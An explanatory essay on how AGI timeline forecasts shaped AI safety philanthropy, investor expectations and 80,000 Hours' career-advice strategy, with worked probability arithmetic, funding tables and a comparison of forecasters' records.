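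A funder can rely heavily on an AI forecast and still barely react when it changes, because a cause with very high stakes can keep its rank across a wide range of probabilities. Suppose that good work on AI would be worth 50 times as much as equally good work on housing policy if transformative AI came by 2036, and nothing otherwise. If the probability of transformative AI by then is 10%, the AI work is worth five times as much in expectation. At 20% it is worth ten times as much, and it stays ahead unless the probability drops below 2%.

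Karnofsky based his 10% estimate more on long discussions with three friends who did AI research than on surveys. The friends were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, and he warned that they weren't a representative sample. In the survey he found most useful, the median researcher gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024, but Karnofsky thought most respondents had answered off the cuff. One of the first big AI safety budgets therefore rested partly on Amodei's views. Amodei and Olah later helped to found Anthropic, and Amodei now makes the best-known company forecasts.

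Tuna and Moskovitz had some interest in AI before Karnofsky published his forecast. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, they had already given $1 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Another $30 million, for OpenAI's nonprofit, followed in 2017.

### Cotra's model and who acted on it

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a much more detailed forecast, known as the biological anchors report. She used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, then estimated when somebody could afford that much. Her median date was about 2050.

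Training GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10²³ arithmetic operations. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of the report, puts the remaining gap at roughly twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. If effective computing power (the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently researchers use it) grows by a factor *g* each year, closing that gap takes 12 ÷ log₁₀(*g*) years.

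- At 3.6 times a year, the growth Cotra expected, it takes about 22 years, until 2042.
- At 10.7 times a year, the growth that Epoch AI later measured, it takes about 12 years, until 2032.

Cotra's own date was later than 2042 because her model averaged several guesses about the computing power needed and assumed that growth in spending would eventually slow. Her largest error was underestimating how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computing needed for a given result. She expected them to add about 30% a year to effective computing power, but the real figure was nearer 200%. She had based her estimate mostly on one paper about image recognition, and she wrote that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had spent the least time on. With the corrected growth rates, a later version of the model by her colleague Tom Davidson gives AGI in 2030 instead of 2043.

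In August 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). There is little sign that spending rose sharply afterwards. Two years later, the team that funds technical safety research gave only $46 million, which the chief executive has since called a slow start.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks Cotra's long timeline did damage. His Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted money from Open Philanthropy, whose staff, he recalls, told him that Cotra's report was representative of the views that would decide whether he got it. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) argued that mistaken long timelines "were in control of funding" and asked for evidence that anyone with shorter timelines had ever controlled substantial sums.

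Some people who knew the organisation disagreed with him. In the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one wrote that most of its AI safety money had gone to work aimed at timelines shorter than 30 years, because many staff thought they could do the most good in those futures. This is consistent with a median forecast of 2050. Suppose that AI has a 25% chance of arriving early, and that a dollar of safety work does five times as much good if it does. The expected benefit is then 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 from the early case and 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 from the late case, so about 62% of it comes from early arrival, which the funder considers unlikely.

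These replies are recollections, and nobody in the discussion produced grant records sorted by timeline. But Karnofsky's posts support them, since he picked a 20-year window in 2016 and argued for acting on a 10% chance. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum also described a 2017 exercise in which staff of an Oxford institute gave their median dates for AGI. The median of the eight answers was 2034.

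The forecast a funder publishes may also differ from the one it acts on. Another LessWrong commenter recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy. The speakers reportedly took short timelines seriously but wanted to keep this quiet, because they feared others would decide AI was worth getting into without accepting that it was dangerous. If this is right, comparing published forecasts with published grants will miss some of the forecasts' influence.

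### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

The Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, made the most explicit link between a forecast and money. In September 2022 it offered prizes for arguments that would change its beliefs about AI. Nick Beckstead, who wrote the announcement, gave his probabilities and the levels that would significantly change the fund's thinking. He wrote that better answers would affect how the fund allocated hundreds of millions of dollars.

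| Question | Beckstead's estimate | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by January 1, 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI by January 1, 2100 | 60% | 30% | – |
| Human extinction or a similar disaster through loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |

He defined AGI as AI that could transform the world as much as programs able to do any human job for $25 an hour or less. An argument that moved the fund to one of these thresholds would earn $500,000. Moving the 2043 estimate below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million.

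These targets were demanding. Moving a judge from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to 10% (odds of 1 to 9) takes evidence that is 2.25 times as likely to turn up if AGI isn't coming by 2043 as if it is. Moving a judge from 20% to 45% takes evidence about 3.3 times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't, and reaching 75% takes a factor of 12. An essay that rearranges facts the judges already know will rarely provide evidence that strong.

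FTX went bankrupt that November, while the contest was still open. The Future Fund's team resigned, and Beckstead added a note that the prizes would very probably never be paid. The fund's AI spending collapsed for a reason unrelated to AI, and nobody found out whether it would have followed its own rule.

Open Philanthropy (2023) took over the idea with a smaller contest, worth $225,000, for essays on the chance of AGI by 2043 and the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. The staff who judged it put the chance of AGI by 2043 at anywhere from about 10% to about 45%. Either figure would have made the Future Fund rethink its giving, but Open Philanthropy was able to run a large AI programme without resolving this disagreement.

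One of the boldest of the 135 entries was *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). It argued that AI cheap and capable enough to do nearly all valuable work would require many separate steps, and that the chance of all of them happening in time was tiny. If ten steps each have a 60% chance, for example, the chance of all ten happening is 0.6%. The result depends heavily on the estimate for each step, which has to assume that the earlier steps have succeeded. The seventh step is probably easier once AI has achieved the first six. If each of the ten steps had a 90% chance instead, the overall chance would be 35%.

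That essay didn't win. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists two first-prize essays, one on what financial markets expected of AI and one questioning an argument for sudden loss of control. It also announces a $75,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament that Schukraft called the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views. In the forum discussion, he said he didn't think the entries had collectively moved the judges' views "a ton", so there was no good reason to expect a change in grants.

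Yudkowsky complained that the prizes predictably went to people arguing for longer timelines and lower risk, although events then went the other way. The winners were more sceptical than the judges, as one would expect in a contest for the best challenges, but the rules also allowed arguments for shorter timelines to win. Later evidence supports him on the tournament. A commenter on his post noted that the tournament's superforecasters, who had excellent records on shorter-term questions, had expected the most expensive AI training runs to cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030. Cotra's report had predicted $1 billion runs by 2025 and was much closer.

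Funders also pay for forecasts, so the forecasts aren't an entirely independent cause of their spending. Open Philanthropy employed Cotra and Davidson, and in December 2022 it recommended $6.3 million for the Forecasting Research Institute. Its recent grants include a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, whose measurements many forecasters use. Funders that already take AI seriously pay for more research on when advanced AI will arrive, then cite that research to explain their priorities. This doesn't make the forecasts wrong, and some of the research they funded reached conclusions they didn't share.

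### The increase in giving in 2025 and 2026

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, spent most of his career there on global health and was at first sceptical about the AI work. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he wrote that people with short AGI timelines had made much more accurate predictions than he had. Each year he had half expected progress to slow down, and it hadn't. Accurate predictions about shorter periods are a better reason to listen to forecasters than a vivid story, and they are part of why those who expect AGI soon gained influence over him.

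The March letter also warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, since staff might spend their time setting up new organisations that could absorb more money later. But giving was rising fast within months. The figures below come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, written after August, except the one for GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommends global health programmes.

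| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and training people for the field | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |
| GiveWell's recommendations | – | – | $1 billion committed |

The head of Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity grants gave two main reasons for moving faster. The first was that many experts now think transformative AI could arrive within a few years, and their own timelines had also shortened because of AI's progress in coding, AI companies' revenue and daily use of the tools. The second reason was that Coefficient Giving expects a wave of new donations, which AI safety organisations will be able to use well only if they have grown by then. The grants head added that most of the work would be worth doing even under long timelines.

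A short timeline is a reason to spend sooner because money has less time to be useful. A foundation that invests a dollar at 7% a year has $1.40 after five years, but the money comes too late if transformative AI arrives first. Karnofsky's 10% chance of transformative AI over 20 years works out to about 0.5% a year, so waiting five years would leave an expected $1.37 of useful money, more than the original dollar. If the chance is 15% a year, waiting would leave an expected 62 cents.

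Early money can help a field to grow, so a funder can have good reason to give early even if they expect advanced AI to take decades. For example, in 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its first full cohort had five fellows, and it now trains several cohorts a year of about 100 fellows each.

Some recent changes do depend on the forecast. In 2025 Coefficient Giving set up a team to work out what it should do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. It has also cut back its approval procedures, and it approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who wants to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. These grants might have come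 later, or been smaller, if the staff had still expected transformative AI in 2050.

The forecast is less clearly responsible for the total, because giving also rose in areas where AI timelines hardly matter. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. In November, Reid (2026) announced the next increase, including $2 billion for malaria, in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*. He said that Moskovitz and Tuna had long wanted to give faster, and that more money from other donors would soon make the best opportunities harder to find. He did not cite AI timelines as a reason.

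AI giving would probably have risen steeply in 2026 even if nobody's timeline had changed. The size of that rise is guesswork, because a small research field can't absorb an extra billion dollars as easily as malaria programmes can. Forecasts of the value of AI companies' shares contributed to the increases in both AI and malaria funding. Berger wrote in March that the AI boom seemed likely to produce a surge of new philanthropy, and Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, says that the next $40 billion a year depends on two stock-market listings.

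### What interest rates implied about AGI

Investors' expectations are harder to learn than a funder's, because investors seldom write them down. In their prize-winning essay about markets, the economists Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow tried to infer those expectations from interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon, or dead, have little reason to save, so if either belief were common, borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates. Long-term rates were low when the essay came out in early 2023, so the economists concluded that investors weren't expecting AGI, safe or unsafe, within 30 years.

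In a standard simple model, the interest rate after inflation equals people's impatience plus expected growth in their consumption. With impatience of 1% and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. Cotra's definition of transformative AI implies that the world economy would grow by 20–30% a year, so in this model interest rates would exceed 20%. If people instead thought they had a 5% chance of being killed each year, the rate would rise by about five percentage points.

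Low interest rates in 2023 were strong evidence that most investors didn't expect AGI soon, but weak evidence about whether they gave it a moderate chance, such as 20%. Suppose investors had agreed with Beckstead that AGI had a 20% chance of arriving by 2043, and thought a payment in 2053 would be worth almost nothing to them if it did. A bond paying out in 2053 would then lose about 20% of its value. Spread over 30 years, that loss would raise the bond's annual interest rate by only about 0.7 percentage points, which inflation worries or government borrowing could easily hide.

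One commenter on Yudkowsky's post said that advisers to Open Philanthropy had earned outsized returns by betting on faster AI progress than markets expected. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, when the company raised $124 million. Tuna told Forbes that nobody could yet be sure AI companies would be profitable. Forbes India estimated the stake at $500 million in mid-November 2025. The couple had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle early that year so that any gains would go to charity and to avoid any appearance of a conflict of interest. Neither has said that an AI timeline prompted the investment, and Anthropic's emphasis on safety was an obvious attraction for them.

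### Profit forecasts in share prices

Investors who buy shares in a company are implicitly forecasting its profits. Suppose they value an AI company at $1 trillion, want a return of 10% a year, and think that in five years it will be worth 20 times its annual profit. It must then be worth $1.61 trillion in five years, which requires an annual profit of about $80 billion. Investors who see a 50% chance that the company will become worthless need to expect an annual profit of about $161 billion if it succeeds.

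Debt makes a mistaken forecast more dangerous. Shareholders who overestimate AI lose money they chose to risk, but they gain if it does better than they expected. Bondholders get the same interest however well AI does, and they lose money if the borrower can't pay.

It is unclear how much investment in AI is due to published AI timelines, because investors have plenty of other evidence, including what Coefficient Giving calls unprecedented revenue growth at the leading AI companies. Forecasts of profit also differ from forecasts of AGI, since AI could earn enormous profits without meeting anyone's definition of AGI, and competition could keep the price of AGI low if it arrived. Investment also helps the timelines come true, because it buys computing power, the main source of progress in Cotra's model.

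Berger acknowledged in a footnote to his letter that expecting recent growth to continue is the kind of thinking that can drive bubbles. His organisation is more exposed to a bubble than most charities because it is planning around donations from people who own AI shares. If those shares fell because AI had stopped improving, the loss would matter less, since there would be more time to make AI safe. It would be worse for AI safety funders if lenders lost confidence and share prices collapsed while the models kept improving.

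## 80,000 Hours and careers planned around AGI timelines

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, was also the main funder of 80,000 Hours, a British nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do good. Its name is roughly the number of hours in a career. In early 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on AGI because its staff thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030. It published its reasons, so the forecast's role in that decision is fairly clear, but it is much less clear how many people then changed careers because most of the evidence is self-reported.

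### Why it narrowed its focus

80,000 Hours belongs to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. It ranks the world's problems by how much is at stake, how few people are working on them and how much extra work would help. Risks from AI have topped its list since 2016, but it also kept writing about pandemics, nuclear weapons and factory farming.

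80,000 Hours (2025) gave three reasons for its new strategy when it announced the change on the Effective Altruism Forum. It thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. Governments and companies hadn't yet settled the laws and norms for AI, so people who joined the field soon could influence them. 80,000 Hours also thought it was in a good position to send people into the field.

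AGI forecasts affect career advice mainly by changing how soon people need to be useful. An adviser who expects AGI in 2060 can tell a student to take a doctorate first, while one who thinks it could arrive by 2030 needs people who can contribute within two or three years. 80,000 Hours stopped its headhunting service, which finds candidates for employers, in 2021 because advising seemed to do more good for the money. It restarted the service in 2023, partly because its staff had come to think that transformative AI was more likely to arrive soon, which favours programmes that produce results quickly.

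Without the 2030 forecast, AI would almost certainly have stayed the organisation's top priority. Many staff already saw it that way, and one outside evaluator had guessed that at least three-quarters of any extra resources went to AGI and other global catastrophes. 80,000 Hours itself wrote that its shift towards AGI wasn't, broadly, a big change. The forecast probably explains why the shift was so fast and why the organisation stopped most other research.

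### What changed in practice

80,000 Hours said it would do "little to no investigation" of careers in fields unrelated to AI and would publish almost nothing new about them. Its old articles remain online, but staff promote them less. It continues to cover nuclear security and biosecurity where they affect how the arrival of AGI goes. The job board still lists roles in global health, climate change and animal welfare, but staff spend less time looking for them.

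The organisation also became choosier about whom it advised. The head of its advising team said that applicants who weren't mainly interested in AI would face a higher bar. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that raising its bar for applications had cut advising calls by about 20%. Advisers had also begun to approach talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon, instead of waiting for them to apply.

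Some changes in the same year were unrelated to timelines. The marketing budget fell from about $3 million a year to $1 million because an internal analysis had found that paid advertisements weren't attracting the most promising people cheaply enough.

### The audience and the AI 2027 video

The figures below come from the same review and predate the new strategy, so they show how many people a change in the organisation's advice could reach.

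| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits | 3.5 million | 4.6 million | 6.6 million |
| Hours of podcast listening and viewing | 129,000 | 275,000 | 375,000 |
| Newsletter subscribers | 179,000 | 279,000 | 563,000 |
| Applications for advice | 909 | 5,663 | 9,444 |
| Advising calls | 284 | 1,423 | 1,317 |

In 2024 there was one call for every seven applications, and people who had a call rated its usefulness 6.03 out of 7 on average.

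The organisation reached its largest audience with a 34-minute YouTube video about AI 2027, released in July 2025. The video team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) reported 8.9 million by December, and *New Video* (Messinger and Floyd, 2026) reported that the total had passed 10 million by the following March. That is about ten views for every person who visited the scenario's own website in its first weeks, so the video probably introduced many people to the forecast.

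The average viewer watched 29% of the video, or about ten minutes. It cost about $160,000 including staff time, or 11 cents per hour watched. Messinger, who ran the video team, thought an hour of watching could be worth anywhere from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the website. By that estimate, the video's 1.4 million hours of viewing would equal between 4,700 and 470,000 hours of reading. Visitors spent 157,000 hours on the website in 2024, so the video may have been worth anywhere from about eleven days to three years of website use at that rate.

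She also wrote that her team had no good data on who was watching or whether the video changed what viewers did. When an animal charity worker asked her what the team was evaluating for, she replied that it had no final measure yet. The views are therefore evidence only of exposure, the first of the five steps of influence.

### How it counts changed careers

A *plan change* is a shift in someone's intended or actual career that the person or an adviser attributes to career advice. 80,000 Hours' *Update on number of significant plan changes* (2016) counted a change as significant if someone said the organisation had caused them to change the career they intended to pursue, in a way they thought would do more good over their lifetime. An earlier definition required a 20% shift in the person's confidence in a plan. Staff found this hard to measure, as 80,000 Hours' *New definition of a significant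 plan change* explains, and planned to check separately, every year or two, what people would have done without the advice.

By 2018 staff at 80,000 Hours were also scoring plan changes at 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points, or negative points for harm. They based the score on how likely the change was to happen anyway and how much more good the person would now do. Staff added the points together, so one change worth 1,000 outweighed 99 worth 10, and the total could depend on their judgments about a handful of people.

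The organisation later measured plan changes in years of valuable work, but says it doesn't put much weight on those estimates. An outside researcher pointed out that any such figure depends on how valuable AI safety work is. Someone who thinks AGI is far off may value a move from medicine to AI safety at zero or less. So 80,000 Hours can't use its impact estimates to show that its forecast was right, because the estimates depend on that forecast.

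More recent counts rely on different people's judgment.

| What 80,000 Hours counted | Whose judgment it relies on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Significant plan changes by the end of 2015 | Users | 453 |
| Users who saw more than a 30% chance that it caused them to take a new job or graduate course (2022 review) | Users | 266 of 2,138 |
| New job board placements, from a survey of 91 employers | Employers | About 181 |
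| Headhunting searches from 2023 to mid-2025 that affected who got a job | Employers and staff | 24 of 491 |

The 266 users estimated how likely they were to have made the move anyway, which is more informative than a simple yes. But if each of them put the chance that 80,000 Hours made the difference at just over 30%, it would have caused only about 80 of the 266 moves. In the same survey, about half of the users said that 80,000 Hours had increased the good they did, while 26 people (about 1%) said it had reduced it, mentioning demoralisation and jobs that suited them badly. Unhappy users who had drifted away were probably less likely to answer. For one of its user surveys, 80,000 Hours staff sent personal messages to people their programmes had helped and emailed people whose success stories they had already recorded.

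Employers' answers are better evidence of action because they concern people who were hired. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) reports that applicants from the job board made up about 21% of the top candidates at the 45 employers that gave usable answers. But some of these applicants might have found the same jobs elsewhere.

The headhunting count is the strictest. In 15 cases in the first half of 2025, the employer hired someone who hadn't applied by another route and whom it wasn't otherwise considering. The search very likely changed who got those jobs, but it may not have changed anyone's career much, since a candidate for an AI safety role may already have been doing similar work.

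### Outside surveys and people who changed course

The 2024 EA Survey, which polls people in the effective altruism movement, asked what had been important in getting them involved. 80,000 Hours was the most common answer, at 59%. When respondents named the largest influences on their ability to do good, 34% chose 80,000 Hours, which came second to personal connections. These figures don't come from 80,000 Hours' own user survey, but respondents could name several influences, and many of them don't work on AI. Open Philanthropy once surveyed people about how they came to work on the long-term future, which includes AI risk, and according to an 80,000 Hours staff member, many of them considered 80,000 Hours a factor.

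Some people also appear to reach AI safety by other routes. 80,000 Hours (2026) said in an August 2026 job advertisement that about half of the people hired for the roles it searched for had never been in its database.

None of these measures shows whether anyone left university or a job because of an AGI timeline. Individual stories can show this, but they are few and hard to generalise from. One is Kokotajlo's resignation from OpenAI, but he already expected AGI within a few years, so nobody else's prediction changed his mind. 80,000 Hours added at least five career stories to its website between 2023 and mid-2025, including those of the AI safety researchers Neel Nanda and Ethan Perez. It chose these stories as successes, and Katie Hearsum, the subject of another, now chairs the board of 80,000 Hours' own charity.

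80,000 Hours (2026) estimates that only a few thousand people in the world work on the risks of advanced AI, which puts a rough upper limit on how many have moved into the field because of AGI timelines. Many of them joined before short timelines were common, and even all of them together would be a tiny group beside the two million or more students implied by Gallup's survey. The limit excludes people who left a degree over AGI to do something else, such as starting a company.

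### Two swings in expert opinion

Expert opinion on AGI changed direction twice within about a year of the announcement, so it is possible to check whether 80,000 Hours' strategy depended on the forecast. Rob Wiblin, who hosts its podcast, described the first change in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026).

AGI timelines shortened in late 2024 and early 2025, after OpenAI produced its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Timelines lengthened in the second half of 2025 for several reasons. The models had trained on mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. People had hoped the skill would carry over to messier tasks such as booking a flight, but it mostly didn't. More than two-thirds of the improvement also seemed to come from giving the models longer to think, which costs money every time somebody asks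 a question. Over the year, the median date for AGI on Metaculus moved from July 2031 to November 2033.

By the time Wiblin published this explanation, opinion was already reversing. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded on July 3, he said the earlier episode might be the worst-timed thing he had ever published. After using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, tens of thousands of programmers had come to believe they could leave an AI agent to finish a substantial project. He was also much less worried about thinking time, because Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had found that as the tasks in METR's test got longer, the cost of having an AI complete one stayed at about 3% of the cost of having a human do it.

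The main evidence on the other side was that AI was still bad at messy jobs. Claude had managed a shop in San Francisco for about three months, and the shop's bank balance had fallen from $94,000 to $64,000, mostly because of the rent.

Wiblin described how surprised he would be if AI companies fully automated their own research by various dates. All his answers moved forward by at least a year.

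| His reaction to full automation of AI research | In January 2026 | In July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shocked | 2027 | 2026 |
| Could imagine it | 2028 | 2027 |
| Plausible | 2029 or 2030 | 2028 |

On both occasions he also saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s.

Some of this movement reflected changes in mood. In a February 2026 update to the first piece, 80,000 Hours argued that the relative calm of October 2025 had probably been an overreaction and that the renewed urgency probably was too. Epoch AI's index of AI ability, which combines about 40 tests, supports this. The index had been rising two to three times faster since September 2024 than before, and it kept rising at that rate while opinion moved toward calm and then back to urgency.

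### Whether the strategy and the advice followed

80,000 Hours didn't soften its strategy when AGI forecasts moved later. It grew from about 37 staff in 2024 to 50 by early 2026. In May, Koehler (2026) advertised eight more jobs and wrote that the organisation was trying to scale up significantly that year.

80,000 Hours has since changed the wording of its announcement, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). Through January 2026, the copy on its website called AGI "by 2030" plausible. The page now says "within the next decade". According to a footnote, staff think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, but neither period has more than half of the probability. The median could therefore fall before or after 2035. For example, a 30% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance between 2030 and 2035 would put it at about 2033, but 10% and 20% would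 put it after 2035.

The new wording appeared just as many experts were moving their dates earlier again. In its new strategy document, published in May 2026, 80,000 Hours said that AI able to do most economically valuable thinking work would likely exist "by 2040, and potentially much sooner". It explains in a footnote that it chose a conservative date so that the document wouldn't go out of date, and asks readers not to treat it as its current view. Comparing "by 2030", "within the next decade" and "by 2040" would therefore wrongly suggest that 80,000 Hours had moved its forecast back by ten years.

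Keeping the strategy through both swings was reasonable. A delay of a little over two years in the Metaculus forecast doesn't make AI a less important problem, and Wiblin argued in January that even ten years would be an uncomfortably short time to prepare. But if the strategy is right for 2036 as well as for 2030, it depended on the staff coming to see AGI as perhaps ten years away instead of several decades, and not on the 2030 date.

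This makes it hard to say what evidence would change the organisation's mind. In 2025 it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong. The May 2026 document says that the strategy would change if staff no longer thought AI was the most pressing problem, but it gives no date or event that would lead them to that conclusion.

Shorter timelines seem to have changed what Wiblin recommends to governments and companies. In 2023 he decided against signing an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. By July 2026 he thought the benefits of slowing down were about to outweigh the downsides, and he gave shorter timelines as a reason.

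The organisation's career advice also changed. In the 2025 announcement, it suggested that readers check whether they were acting in line with their best-guess timelines and consider work that would have an impact sooner. Its new career guide, published by Penguin Random House in May 2026, adds two chapters on AI. In an interview about the book with Qureshi (2026), co-founder Benjamin Todd described three scenarios, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and said that not everyone needs to bet on the earliest. A senior official can influence AI policy now, whereas a new graduate may have much more influence after ten years of work.

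While forecast timelines were getting shorter, the advice became more cautious about relying on them. It also became more practical for people who want to move quickly. Todd's plan for getting into AI risk work within months starts with reading a short list of essential texts, taking an introductory course, and asking people at the organisations one would like to join what to do in the next three months. The next steps are to apply widely and finish a small project to show employers. Todd said that many of the unfilled jobs are in management, communications and policy, and that people can move into them without a background in AI.

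Todd also gave advice to people who don't plan to work on AI. He thinks it makes little sense for a student who could become a consultant to retrain as a plumber. The difference in pay is large, so even if AI lowers consultants' pay and raises plumbers', it might be a long time before plumbers earn more. He thinks the student would do better to choose office work that depends on social skills, management or judgment in messy situations. He also thinks the case for a trade is stronger than it used to be for someone who was already undecided between a trade and college.

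Some of the forecasts behind this advice come from AI company staff. Todd cited Jack Clark of Anthropic, who gave a 60% chance that AI companies will have automated AI research by the end of 2028. Todd said that staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind had told him similar things. He also relied on forecasters with good records, some of whom saw a 10% chance of this starting in 2026. Readers who think company staff are biased have reason to discount their forecasts more than those of the other forecasters.

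### Objections and replies

The longest objection in the Forum discussion came from a reader who supported the new work but wanted 80,000 Hours to do it under another name. The reader argued that the organisation had spent thirteen years building trust and a prominent website for people with all kinds of concerns, and that smaller groups couldn't replace it quickly. The change might be a mistake even if AGI were five years away, the reader added, because people who know how to prevent nuclear war or pandemics would be needed immediately, whether or not they accept short timelines.

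A staff member replied that a separate website was still possible, but that the main question was how to use the existing staff and website. The site didn't reflect how urgent they thought AI was. They also said that nuclear and biological risks remained very important, that the old articles would still be useful to people sceptical about AI, and that there were real downsides for other causes.

80,000 Hours had already accepted in the announcement that other causes would be more neglected. It named Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good as alternatives, and hoped that others would start new ones. The argument about limited staff was stronger in early 2025 than it is now. An organisation of 50 people could probably spare two or three to keep its research on other careers up to date. It chooses not to because it thinks those people would do more good working on AI, and a reader who doubts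 the forecast has little reason to agree.

Some critics thought the organisation was relying too heavily on one forecast. It replied that it was "taking a bet" that might turn out badly but looked right given what it knew. Forecasts swung in 2025 and 2026, but the strategy would have been much the same for any AGI date from 2028 to 2036, so the criticism is weaker than it first seemed. It still applies if AGI arrives in 2060 or never, as some critics expect.

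Another concern is that people defer to the advice. If thousands of people rely on one organisation's view of AI, a mistake in that view will affect them all in the same way, whereas the mistakes of people who thought separately would partly cancel out. 80,000 Hours staff thought they had probably pushed some people too far in 2017, when the organisation recorded unusually many valuable career changes per adviser. One explanation they gave for the high number was that advisers had been more forceful in encouraging AI safety work.

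In its published replies, the organisation puts much of the responsibility on readers and the people who refer them. Its career guide is meant to help readers compare problems for themselves. When a student group organiser asked how to handle the new focus, Binksmith, the chief of staff, suggested offering students several career advice services and adding more caveats when recommending 80,000 Hours. The head of advising said that people benefit from sketching their options and naming the problems they care about even if the organisation then turns them down, but admitted that rejection could make them lose momentum.

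Before 2025, one critic had made nearly the opposite complaint, that casual visitors to the website couldn't tell how convinced the organisation was about AGI and might book a call without knowing what the adviser would recommend. The announcement largely fixed this, because a student who expects AGI in 2060 can now learn before applying that the advisers expect it much sooner, and can seek advice elsewhere.

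## How much weight a forecast should have in a career decision

A student choosing a course for next year can't wait until forecasters agree about AI. She may want to know how long she has to work on AI's risks before it is too late to help, or how soon employers will need fewer people in the ordinary career she wants. In both cases, the date of AGI usually matters less than things she can find out for herself, such as how much a course would improve her work and how hard it would be to change direction later.

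### How far apart the forecasts are

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts had a median year of 2050 for AGI, but they gave a wide range. Assuming that AGI arrives this century, they gave it a 25% chance of coming by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

Users of prediction websites expect AGI much sooner. According to AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* (2026), which compiles forecasts from Metaculus and a similar site, Manifold, in June they gave AGI a 55% chance of arriving before 2030. The list also shows an 80% chance before 2039 and a 78% chance before 2040. These can't both be right, so differences of a few points mean little. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, gives a median of 2038 and an 80% range of 3 to 100 years.

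| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Most of the panel agrees that a commercial AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Ord | AI doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress, and could take over the world if its goals were wrong | Median 2038 |
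| AI Digest | AGI, as each site's question defines it | 55% before 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather have AI researchers than a team of the best human ones | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top experts at virtually every task | 35–65% before 2028 |

Part of the gap comes from different definitions. A superhuman AI researcher does one job inside one company, while the Institute's AGI must be able to do every office job and be on sale at a limited price. AI could take over AI research in 2027 and still need years to meet the Institute's definition.

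The last row is harder to reconcile with the first. An AI that beat top experts at virtually every task would easily outdo 90th-percentile professionals, and a public release at a reasonable price would probably follow within a few years. Yet the Institute's experts gave AGI only about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039 (25% of 80%). Some of the difference is because they answered six months before METR published its report on Anthropic, and the rest is disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

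### How the forecasts have done so far

Forecasts for 2050 can't be checked yet, but many shorter-term ones can. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months tended to take six to 18 months.

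| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026 |

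Todd had expected faster progress than most forecasters on both tests, and he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving such a mathematics problem by December 2027.

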